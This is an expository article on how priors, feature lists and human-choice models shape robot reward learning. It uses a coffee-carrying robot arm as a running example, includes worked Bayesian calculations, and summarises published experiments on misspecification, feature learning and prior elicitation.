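# Errors in the priors and preference models that people give to robots

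## How human knowledge enters a learning robot

Reward learning is the branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot infers what people want from what they show it, tell it or choose. A reward is a number that scores behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Engineers can write the scoring rule by hand, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why that often goes badly. Success in a household is hard to define and harder to measure, and a machine that maximises a poorly written score may score well while failing at the task. Learning the score from people avoids some of this trouble but still requires people to make assumptions. Before the robot receives any evidence, somebody has decided which aspects of the task can matter, which answers are plausible, and how to interpret what a person does. An error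 in any of these decisions affects whatever the robot learns afterwards.

The evidence comes in many forms. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task and the robot infers the reward that the demonstration serves. In preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011, a person compares behaviours and picks the better one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, add physical corrections, spoken instructions and use of the off switch, and treat all of these forms as choices from a set of options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the act is evidence that carrying on would have been worse.

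### The coffee-carrying arm

In one scene used to study how robots learn from people, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) used an early version of this scene, in which a person who dislikes the cup's angle or height pushes the arm to correct it. Only the person knows what the arm should be doing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) put the arm over a cluttered table with a laptop on it, first in simulation and then with a real arm.

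A trajectory is the path the robot takes through the task, from start to end. In the simulation of Merker and colleagues it consists of 21 waypoints. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour that people may care about, and their arm has four that matter: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. Adding up a feature's values over all the waypoints gives one number per feature for the whole trajectory. The reward is then a weighted sum:

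R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, φ₁(ξ) is its value on the first feature, and w₁ is that feature's reward weight (many papers write θ for w). A positive weight on laptop distance means farther is better, a weight of zero means distance from the laptop doesn't matter, and a negative weight on height means the cup should stay low.

Learning weights has an advantage over copying a path because weights carry over to new situations, though wrong weights carry over too. In an example from Losey and colleagues, after a person corrects the arm towards one table, the arm also moves closer to a second table.

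### From a choice to a belief

The robot does not know w, so it spreads probability over the possible values. The distribution it starts with is the prior, P(w). When evidence D arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior:

P(w | D) = P(D | w) × P(w) / P(D)

The new probability of a set of weights is its old probability multiplied by how likely a person with those weights would have been to produce this evidence, then divided by P(D) so that the probabilities add up to one. To calculate P(D | w), called the likelihood, the robot needs a human model, which is a rule for how likely a person is to give each response, given what the person wants.

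The usual rule is the Boltzmann-rational model. It makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(c | w) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

The sum runs over every option c′ that was open to the person. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. Jeon and colleagues start from the assumption that a person, on average, chooses an option within some margin of the best, and derive the formula as the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions. This is a reason to use the formula when better information is lacking, but it doesn't show that real people's mistakes have this shape.

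A preference query shows a person two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. With only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

Only the difference in reward counts. Any feature on which the two trajectories are equal drops out of the calculation.

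### One answer, worked through

Suppose the person either cares about the laptop (w = 2) or does not (w = 0), and the prior probability of caring is 0.2. The robot shows two trajectories that differ only by one unit of distance from the laptop, and the person picks the farther one. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives this choice a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, if the person cares, because the difference in reward is 2. If the person does not care, the difference is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

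| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of this answer | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the laptop (w = 2) | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.176 | 0.31 |
| Does not care (w = 0) | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.69 |

One answer has raised the probability of caring from 0.2 to about 0.31. The robot still assigns indifference a higher probability, and the prior determines how many more such answers would reverse that. If the person had picked the nearer trajectory, the probability of caring would have fallen to about 0.06. That answer would have been more informative, since an indifferent person gives it half the time and a caring person only 12% of the time.

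The result also depends on β, which somebody had to choose. With β = 5, the farther answer raises the probability to 0.33, hardly more than before, but a single nearer answer lowers it to roughly 2 in 100,000. One mistaken answer can therefore nearly rule out the truth about a person who does care. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) likewise reports that, in simulations, setting β too high damages the inference more than setting it too low, and that the robot's confidence rises with the assumed β. The choices alone cannot determine β, because a weight of 2 with β = 1 predicts exactly the same answers as a weight of 1 with β = 2. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a reference task in which the reward is already known.

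### Feature list, prior and human model

People supplied everything in that calculation except the answer. The idea that laptop distance might matter came from the feature list, the 0.2 was the prior, and the 0.88 and the 0.5 came from the human model.

A robot's feature list can be too short. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, so it interprets the push as a request to move closer to the table.

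A prior can carry over mistakes from earlier learning. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who demonstrates the coffee task while paying little attention to how close the mug comes to the person. If the robot then takes what it learned as the prior for a round of preference queries, it starts with a misleading weight on that distance and uses its early questions to correct it.

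As for the human model, *I Know What You Meant* (2020) considers a novice who struggles to keep the cup from flipping over while guiding the arm. The Boltzmann formula sums over the options the person had, but the robot cannot observe those options in a demonstration. If it assumes that the novice could have held the cup level, it treats a tilted cup as her choice and underestimates how much she cares about spilling, when in fact she lacked the skill to keep the cup level.

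### Noise, misspecification and underspecification

People can give bad answers even when these inputs are right. They misjudge distances and press the wrong key, and the Boltzmann-rational model allows for some of these errors. In the worked example, a caring person picks the nearer trajectory 12% of the time. Over a hundred similar questions, she will choose the farther one about 88 times and an indifferent person about 50 times, so the two are easy to tell apart. More data averages out the errors as long as they are random and the model has their frequency about right.

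Misspecification is an error in the robot's assumptions, such as a missing feature or a wrong human model, and more data of the same kind may not fix it. Suppose a person cares only about keeping hot coffee away from herself, but the robot's features include distance to the laptop and not distance to people. The laptop is right beside her, so every trajectory that keeps clear of her also keeps clear of the laptop. She therefore chooses the path farther from the laptop 88 times in 100, just as someone who cared about the laptop would, and the posterior probability that she cares about it approaches 1. If somebody later moves the laptop to the far side of the table, the robot's arm will steer the coffee away from the laptop and towards her.

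The robot could not have detected the error from the data, because one of its hypotheses fitted the answers perfectly. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, attribute this problem to Bayesian inference, which finds which of the robot's hypotheses is most likely without testing whether any of them is right. They propose checking how well the best hypothesis explains the person's input, but concede that a robot can still mistake misspecification for slight noise when a wrong hypothesis explains the input fairly well.

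The harm from these errors varies widely. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that treating an irrational person as noisily rational can make a robot's inferences so poor that it would do better to keep its prior unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues, however, cite work on robots that are wrong about which options a person had, in which some of the errors do no harm. The direction of an error seems to matter more than its size. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns the people who rate language models' answers, cites evidence that neural networks often tolerate a good deal of random error in their training labels, but that errors consistently favoring one direction persist after standard training, and a larger dataset does not reliably remove them.

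Whether an error counts as noise or misspecification depends on the model. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people err mostly when two trajectories are nearly equally good, and almost never when one is far better. But someone who presses the wrong key one time in ten does so on obvious questions too. Those slips are random, yet a robot using the plain Bradley-Terry model treats each one on an obvious question as strong evidence for the wrong weights. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one remedy, from 2017 work by Paul Christiano and others, which is to assume that the person follows the model in 90% of cases and answers at random in the rest.

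A feature is underspecified when the robot can represent it but the teaching gave too little information about it. If the two trajectories in the query had passed the laptop at the same distance, a person who cared about that distance and one who didn't would each have picked either trajectory with probability 0.5. The probability that the person cares would then have stayed at 0.2, even after a thousand such questions.

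Demonstrations produce the same gap less obviously. Merker and colleagues imagine a teacher who concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so her demonstrations pass the laptop at many different distances. They give each feature its own rationality coefficient, which measures how much care the teacher took over that feature. When the laptop's coefficient is close to zero, every possible weight on laptop distance makes the demonstrations equally likely, so the robot cannot tell whether the teacher does not mind about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it. A robot that uses a single β for all features misses this gap. It takes the varied distances as evidence that the laptop hardly matters and becomes confident in a mistaken conclusion. The robot needs different evidence, such as a query whose two trajectories differ in laptop distance.

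### When a neural network learns the reward

Because good features are seldom available in advance, much recent work replaces the weighted sum with a neural network trained to output the reward. People still supply a feature list, a prior and a human model, but in different places. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) is a fairly clear example. Its reward for a robot arm is the sum of a "prior reward", which a person or a language model writes beforehand, and a correction that a network learns from preference queries. The network's inputs, such as the positions of the gripper and the objects, take the place of the feature list, and training cannot restore what they leave out. The prior is a bell curve centred on the prior reward. In the mathematics it penalises large corrections, but in practice the researchers cap the correction instead. The human model is the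 Bradley-Terry formula, which is now part of the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

They also tested bad versions of these inputs. When they reversed the prior reward, so that it scored good behaviour as bad, the system still reached a 100% success rate, because the correction network receives the prior's value and can learn to reverse it. Wrong answers did more damage: on a button-pressing task, with a hand-written prior of the right sign, success fell from 98.8% when 10% of the answers were wrong to 46.0% when 15% were. Abundant feedback can evidently repair a bad prior, but a scripted teacher gave these answers, at a standard rate of 50 for every 5,000 training steps, and few owners of a coffee-carrying arm would have the patience to give that many.

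Some systems model human choice with a trained network, which nobody can inspect the way they could a formula. *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose reward model for robots, takes videos of both trajectories together and learns to output the preferred one directly. This raised its score for ranking trajectories from 0.325 under the Bradley-Terry formula to 0.655. The assumptions about how people choose are now in the network and its training data, so there is no β to adjust.

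The change does not remove underspecification either. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three current reward models with human judgements of real robot videos. The models ranked pairs of videos as people did 72% to 77% of the time for picking and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot told to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, yet all three models gave it high rewards. Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mostly of successful runs because researchers seldom record failures and often filter out those they have.

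## Listing what the robot should care about

A person who cares about something outside the robot's feature list cannot communicate it to the robot, but the robot will still learn something when she pushes its arm.

### A push the robot cannot explain

When the woman in the 2018 example from Bobu and colleagues pushes the cup-carrying arm away from her body, the robot moves closer to the table because of how it updates its weights. It first turns the push, which lasts an instant, into a whole corrected trajectory by bending the planned path smoothly in the direction of the force. Then it adds up the features along both paths and shifts the weights in favour of the corrected one:

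w′ = w + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Here ξ_R is the path the robot had planned, ξ_H is the path after the push, Φ lists a path's feature totals, and α sets the size of the step. (Bobu and colleagues work with costs, which a robot minimises, so their signs are the other way round.)

People often change more than one feature by accident. This push moves the cup sideways, away from the woman, and also a little downwards. If the total height along the path falls by 3 units and α is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3. The robot now gives lower paths a better score and carries the cup nearer the table for the rest of the task. The calculation doesn't include the woman's distance from the cup, so the arm may come just as close to her next time.

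A robot that keeps a probability for every possible set of weights can make the same mistake. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely at first: that she wants the cup low, and that she doesn't mind about height. A mostly sideways push is unlikely under both, with a probability of 0.001 if she wants the cup low and 0.0001 if she doesn't mind. Bayes' rule divides by the total, so the robot becomes 91% sure that she wants the cup low. It would have reached the same 91% if the probabilities had been 0.9 and 0.09. The division discards the only sign of a problem, which is that neither hypothesis explained the push. Planning carefully under the remaining uncertainty doesn't help much, because both of the hypotheses the robot is considering are wrong.

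### Comparing the push with the least effort

Bobu and colleagues propose a remedy based on how people push. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup happens to drop, she has used far more effort than lowering it required, so she probably wanted something else. The robot can measure this wasted effort through the rationality coefficient β. Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it from each push.

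Let u be the push, written as a list of torques on the arm's joints, and let |u|² be its effort. The robot searches for u*, the push that would have produced the same feature values with the least effort. The human model assumes that, among all the pushes with this result, a person chooses with probability proportional to exp(−β|u|²). To turn this into a true probability the robot would have to sum over every such push, which takes too long while the arm is moving. It uses a bell curve around u* instead, a shortcut known as a Laplace approximation, and obtains

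P(u | β) ≈ C β^(k/2) exp(−β (|u|² − |u*|²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary and C does not depend on β. A larger β increases the first factor but shrinks the exponential if the person wasted effort. To find the β that fits best, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero. This gives k/(2β) = |u|² − |u*|², and therefore

β = k / (2 (|u|² − |u*|²))

In an example with k = 2, one dimension is downwards, the other is sideways, and only the downward part of a push changes the cup's height. A push with |u|² = 25 that goes almost straight down might have 24 units of effort downwards and 1 sideways. The least effort for the same drop is then |u*|² = 24, so β = 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. A mostly sideways push with the same total effort might have 4 units downwards and 21 sideways, so |u*|² = 4 and β = 2 / (2 × 21), or about 0.05. β is much lower for the second push because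 most of its effort does not help lower the cup.

Whether 0.05 is low depends on the units of force, so the estimate needs calibration. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew and computed β for each. For each feature, they fitted one curve to the β values of relevant pushes, meaning those aimed at a feature on the robot's list, and another to those of irrelevant pushes. When a new push arrives, the robot finds how common its β is under each curve and applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. If a value of 0.05 were nine times as common among irrelevant pushes as among relevant ones, the probability of relevance would be 0.1.

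The weight update then becomes

w′ = w + α ρ [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

where ρ is the probability that the correction was relevant, given both β and the change in features. (The new weights also appear inside ρ, so the robot has to solve for them numerically.) With ρ = 1 this is the ordinary update, and with ρ = 0 the robot learns nothing. With ρ = 0.1, the woman's push would lower the weight on height by 0.03 instead of 0.3.

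### Tests with people

In the first test, twelve people each pushed a seven-jointed arm once while it carried a cup. They had been asked to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn from the pushes. Afterwards Bobu and colleagues ran the calculation on the recorded pushes with different features deleted from the robot's list, so the same push could count as relevant in one run and irrelevant in another. Estimates of β were significantly higher for relevant pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), and those for irrelevant pushes clustered near zero. The irrelevant pushes still produced sizeable changes in the features the robot did have, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned a lot that people did not intend to teach it.

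In the second test, also with 12 people, the arm learned as it went. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, it lacked the feature that the participant had to correct. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot, one that used the ordinary update and one that scaled its updates by relevance. Regret, measured here as how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the ideal path, was lower overall with scaling (F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058). The benefit came from the tasks with a missing feature (p = 0.001). When the robot had the right feature, the two versions did not differ detectably (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the scaled version (p = 0.0046), but did not rate it higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted.

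These results support a fairly narrow claim, because the researchers showed each participant the path to aim for, kept the objects in the same places, and calibrated the relevance curves on similar pushes. A robot in somebody's home would have none of these advantages. Even when the method works perfectly, it only stops the arm from drawing a false conclusion about the table. The arm still has no information about the woman, so she does not get what she asked for.

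### The same check on demonstrations

In 2020 Bobu and colleagues extended the idea to full demonstrations. The robot has more time to calculate after a demonstration than during a push, so it can keep a joint belief over the weights and β. It compares each demonstration with 1,500 sampled trajectories, which stand in for everything the person might have done. If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, the belief concentrates on those weights with a high β. If none does, the belief spreads over all the weights at the lowest values of β. The robot can respond to a low β by stopping to ask for clarification or by discarding the input and carrying on, but this leaves open whether it should obey a person it doesn't understand.

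Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf down to a table, with a laptop in between. The robot's list of features was efficient motion, height above the table, and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked for paths that avoided the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked for paths that kept the coffee away from the person's body, which was not on the list, the robot's confidence was appropriately low under every set of weights.

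The check worked less well in two further cases. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also kept clear of the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop. Other participants took the shortest way round their own bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations did produce low confidence. With all 12 combined, confidence was lower than when people really were avoiding the laptop, but the robot still leaned towards concluding that they cared about it. The check therefore depends on someone happening to give a demonstration in which keeping away from the body doesn't also mean keeping away from the laptop.

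The fourth case was a false alarm. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which was a feature on the list. The robot calculated this feature by adding up the cup's height at every waypoint, so the best path dropped straight to the table and then slid along just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which felt more natural, so a single demonstration did not fit any feature on the list well. Only the 12 demonstrations together clearly identified the right feature. Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing, or that a listed feature's formula does not match what people understand by its name.

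### Teaching a missing feature

Once a robot has noticed that it is missing a feature, it can ask the person to teach that feature alone, as in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020). It could instead ask for more demonstrations and let a neural network work out what was missing, but a demonstration mixes together everything the person cares about. The person teaches the feature with a feature trace, a short movement that starts where the feature is strong and ends where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, she places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

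The robot first runs the check described above. If a correction yields a β below a set threshold, the robot pauses its learning and asks for a number of traces, typically ten. It then uses pairs of positions from these traces to train a small neural network that outputs a value between 0 and 1 for any position of the arm. Within one trace, the earlier position should have the higher value. The training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to these positions instead of whole trajectories, so that a shaky hand has little effect on the result. Across traces, all the starting points should have about the same value, and so should all the end points.

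This produces a lot of data with little effort. A trace of 39 positions, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces contain 7,410, and pairing their starts with each other and their ends with each other adds another 90.

The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push that started the process. It can now explain the push, so it updates the weight of the feature that the push changed most, normally the new one, and replans its path.

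Bobu and colleagues compared this with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations, in three tasks that each lacked one feature. The rewards learned through traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more positions in total. Twelve volunteers then taught three features on a simulated arm, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were far better than untrained networks and somewhat worse than the experts', but the difference from the experts was not significant (p = 0.0964). Rewards built on the volunteers' features were also better than those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. All the volunteers had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which feature to teach. Someone who only feels that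 the arm is "uncomfortable" to be near might not know where to begin a trace.

The researchers also had to choose the network's inputs. In principle, it could have used 27 position coordinates together with the gripper's orientation. Training on both was surprisingly difficult because some of these numbers happened to vary together, so the researchers gave the network positions for some features and orientation for others. To do this, someone had to know in advance which kind of measurement each feature depended on.

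People can also give traces before any failure occurs. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a 2022 journal version of the work, the person teaches each feature separately and only then demonstrates how to combine them. This helps with features that nobody has listed. Merker and colleagues address a different fault, a listed feature that was poorly taught, by having the robot request extra demonstrations.

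### Doing without a list

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, do without a feature list. Their reward is a neural network that takes the state of the robot and the objects around it and returns a score. A few demonstrations give a network very little to learn from, so Mehta and Losey generate comparisons automatically. They distort the path a person demonstrated with smooth random bends and train the network to score the original above each distorted copy. When a person corrects part of a movement, the network learns to score the corrected stretch above both the robot's original attempt and distorted copies of the correction. Preferences already rank one path above another, so the network trains on them directly. The researchers average three networks trained this way into a single reward,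 and an optimiser searches for the path that scores best.

In a study with 15 people, five for each of three tasks, this method needed only two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. On the task of keeping the arm away from the user, the feature missing from the opening example, the robot's regret was lower than with any of three rival methods that also worked without a list. On the other two tasks, it beat two of the three. However, the automatic comparisons assume that what the person did was better than anything close to it, and this assumption always fails for a person who cannot reach across the table.

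Mehta and Losey also tested how much a method can depend on a complete feature list. They simulated 500 people who each gave different weights to three features, which were distance from a bowl, height above the table, and distance from a ball. Each simulated person gave one demonstration and answered ten preference queries. An existing method called DemPref, which learns weights for a given list of features, did better than their network when it had all three. When they removed one, DemPref's regret rose as it received more answers. It had to attribute every answer to the two remaining features, including answers that were about the third, so each round of questions moved the weights further from the truth. By the end, the network did better. The simulated people made noisy but well-meaning choices, as such methods assume, so the missing feature is the only plausible cause.

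In another of their experiments, 10 simulated people taught through demonstrations and corrections. With a complete list of features, the two methods that used features did as well as the network on one task and at least as well on the other two. With one feature missing, the network had lower regret than both methods on two tasks, and on the third it did better than one and as well as the other. With no features, the network did better than both on all three tasks.

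Feature Expansive Reward Learning was one of the losing methods, even though it received ten extra traces for each missing feature. It had beaten a neural network in its own developers' tests. The two results are compatible, because that network learned from demonstrations alone, while the later one also learned from corrections and automatic comparisons. But in each case the researchers' own method won, and nobody has settled which method would serve an ordinary owner better. The evidence does favour using the list if the designer is confident of it.

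### Letting a language model suggest features

A person watching the arm pass over a laptop knows at once what is wrong, because everyone knows about coffee and electronics. Language models have absorbed much of the same common knowledge from text. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use one to fill gaps in the feature list without asking the person anything further. Their system, ALGAE, repeats the following steps:

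1. It learns weights for its current features from the person's demonstrations and computes the path that scores best.
2. It gives a language model both that path and the demonstrated one, with a description of the task and the scene, and asks which single feature explains the difference.
3. The language model writes the code that calculates this feature, and the system adds it to the list.
4. The system learns the weights again and compares the new best path with the demonstration. If they are still too far apart, it goes back to step 2.

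In a simulation of the coffee-carrying arm, the researchers hid one feature at a time and later moved the relevant object to test whether what the robot had learned carried over. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible path and 1 the best, ALGAE scored 0.93 when the hidden feature was distance from the laptop. Asking the language model for a complete list of features at the start scored 0.54, and letting it choose the weights as well scored 0.61. Distance from the person was the hardest feature to recover, though its absence does the most obvious harm. ALGAE had no advantage there, scoring 0.53, the same as a language model that set everything itself, while a random path scored 0.38.

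The set-up was also easier than a real home would be. To decide when to stop, the system compared paths using the true features, which no working robot would have. The scene description named only a person, a laptop and the tabletop, so the language model had few candidates. But Peng and colleagues then tested a four-legged robot with an arm in a cluttered room, on tasks such as watering a plant, and ALGAE's lead over simple prompting grew. They add that the method works only where the language model's priors match what the person wants.

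*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system that deals with this partly by asking the person. A language model proposes hidden preferences that might explain a change in the person's behaviour, and asks them directly when it is unsure.

### Too many features

A missing feature does a lot of damage, but listing everything can also mislead the robot. Irrelevant measurements can vary together with relevant ones, by chance or because of how somebody collected the data, and the robot may then reward the wrong one. Simple prompting tends to produce such long lists. In the cluttered room, the language model included the robot's position relative to every object in sight. A network that reads the whole state takes in just as much.

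Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured the effect in three simulated tasks. They trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known reward, with inputs that included everything needed to work out that reward. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

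| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked new pairs of trajectories almost perfectly but still led to poor behaviour. In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling below zero once the spoon has passed the mouth. Within the examples, this difference was as good a guide as the true distance. A robot that maximised the learned reward moved the spoon past the person's face and behind the head.

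In the reaching task, the inputs included joint angles and speeds that did not affect what counted as success. Performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues left more of these inputs in, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Performance improved drastically when they removed them all. Across the experiments, accuracy on held-out comparisons was only weakly related to how well the robot behaved. Checking a learned reward therefore requires watching what the robot does when it maximises that reward, because the held-out comparisons come from the same narrow range of behaviour as the training data.

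A feature list therefore needs pruning as well as additions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits the list in response to spoken-style corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first adds a feature if the list does not already cover the complaint. It then infers the wider intention and broadens features to match, so that distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronic devices. Finally, it removes features that seem irrelevant. Demonstrations still determine how much weight each feature gets.

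The researchers tested FLEX on small grid worlds where the initial list was wrong in various ways. The table gives scores on the same scale from 0 to 1 for FLEX and three alternatives: ALGAE, which only adds features; a method that starts from an exhaustive list and only removes features; and a single request to the language model to rewrite the list.

| Fault in the list | Adding only | Removing only | Single request | FLEX |
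|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is missing | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| A feature is too narrow | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| A feature is irrelevant | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three faults | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers built these scenarios around FLEX's own three operations, so its lead is not very surprising. In a harder test, a simulated arm received five corrections in a row, and the objects on the table changed between them. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The alternatives got worse as corrections accumulated, partly because they had picked up features that fit an earlier scene only by coincidence. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated FLEX above ALGAE for performing the task (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They watched the arm in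 simulation because some of the competing methods made it move erratically.

Both FLEX and ALGAE ran on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes about coffee and electronics. That improvement may not extend to preferences peculiar to one household. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports that FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. The paper's coffee task includes a wooden bowl, which counts as irrelevant. An owner who treasured the bowl could tell the robot to keep coffee away from it, and FLEX could add that feature to its list. But the language model reviews the whole list at every correction, so a later complaint about the laptop might lead it to remove the bowl.

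## Stating a prior and limiting the damage if it is wrong

Putting a feature on the list makes it possible for the robot to learn that the feature matters, but the robot still needs a prior over reward weights, which describes what people may want. Engineers also state priors over the settings of a skill, such as how high the arm carries the cup past the laptop or how fast it moves. A prior over settings describes which settings probably work best for the task, and it is useful only if the robot can already score its own attempts.

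A robot can find an error in a prior over settings, such as heights, by itself if it tries other settings, measures how well each one works, and moves to a better one. An error in a prior over reward weights is harder to find because the robot scores its attempts with those wrong weights. It needs more evidence from people, and the prior determines how much more.

### Overturning a prior over reward weights

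In the laptop example, the prior probability that the person cares about the laptop was 0.2. The odds, meaning the probability that she cares divided by the probability that she doesn't, were therefore 0.25. Each time she picks the farther trajectory, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.88 / 0.5, or about 1.76. Three such answers raise them to about 1.4, which is a probability of 0.58. A lower prior takes longer to overturn:

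| Prior probability that she cares | Agreeing answers needed to pass one half |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 13 |
| One in a million | 25 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

These counts assume that every answer agrees. A person who cares still picks the nearer trajectory 12% of the time, and one such answer cancels about two and a half of the others. Starting from 0.01, the robot would need about 15 questions on average.

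No answer can raise a prior of zero, because zero times anything is zero. A designer should therefore give some probability to every option that is at all possible. This costs little. Reserving 1% for an unlikely weight leaves 99% for the others, whereas ruling it out makes the mistake permanent. Leaving a feature off the list has the same effect as a prior that puts all its probability on a weight of zero. (An engineer may still forbid a setting because it is dangerous, but that is a limit on what the robot may do and not a belief about what is best.)

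### Getting a prior from an expert

Prior elicitation is the process of turning an expert's knowledge into a probability distribution. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, survey methods that go back to the 1960s. Few people can draw a probability curve, so an interviewer usually asks for a few points on it and fits the curve afterwards. For the height at which the arm should pass the laptop, the interview might go like this:

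1. The engineer asks the operator for the median, the height that the best setting is equally likely to be above or below. She answers 30 cm.
2. He asks her to split the range below 30 cm into two equally likely parts. She answers 26 cm, the lower quartile.
3. He asks the same about the range above 30 cm. She answers 34 cm, the upper quartile.
4. She checks her answers. If they are right, she should be equally willing to bet on each of the four ranges.
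5. He fits a distribution to the three numbers. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.9 cm matches them.
6. He shows her what the curve implies, such as a 95% chance that the best height is between 18 and 42 cm. If that surprises her, she changes her answers and he fits the curve again.

Mikkola and colleagues report that people estimate medians better than averages when a quantity's distribution is lopsided, and that they are poor at judging variance. The engineer could ask the operator for quantiles, such as the median and quartiles, or could name fixed ranges and ask how probable each one is, perhaps by having the operator distribute a pile of chips among them. In an experiment with 103 people, asking for quantiles gave slightly but consistently better results than asking for probabilities. Asking for more numbers than the curve requires also helps. The answers will conflict a little,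 but a compromise between them usually represents the operator's knowledge better than an exact fit to fewer answers.

Even careful answers don't settle how likely extreme values are. The operator's three numbers also fit a Cauchy distribution, a curve with a similar hump but much thicker tails. At 60 cm, the bell curve has fallen to about 3 millionths of its peak, while the Cauchy curve is still at nearly 2% of its peak, a fraction about 6,000 times as large. Asking the operator which curve is right won't help much, because people are bad at estimating tiny probabilities. The engineer therefore makes the choice, often without noticing, by picking a familiar curve. Mikkola and colleagues warn that tails that are too thin can bring the prior into conflict with the data, and that tails that are too thick may lead the system to ignore sound parts of the expert's knowledge.

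Settings also depend on each other. A fast arm may need to pass higher above the laptop than a slow one, and a separate prior for each setting leaves this out. People struggle to estimate correlations, so the interviewer can look for quantities that the expert can judge separately. For example, someone comparing two drugs can estimate the effect of one and then how many times stronger the other is.

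#### Asking about choices instead of weights

An operator knows what 30 cm looks like, but a reward weight of 2 means nothing to her because it has meaning only within the model. For such quantities, many statisticians prefer to ask experts about things they could observe and infer the prior from their answers.

In the laptop example, a prior of 0.2 implies that a new owner will pick the farther trajectory with probability 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.58. A designer who can't state a prior directly can still compare this prediction with her experience. If she expects 80 owners in 100 to pick the farther trajectory, the prior that matches this expectation is about 0.79.

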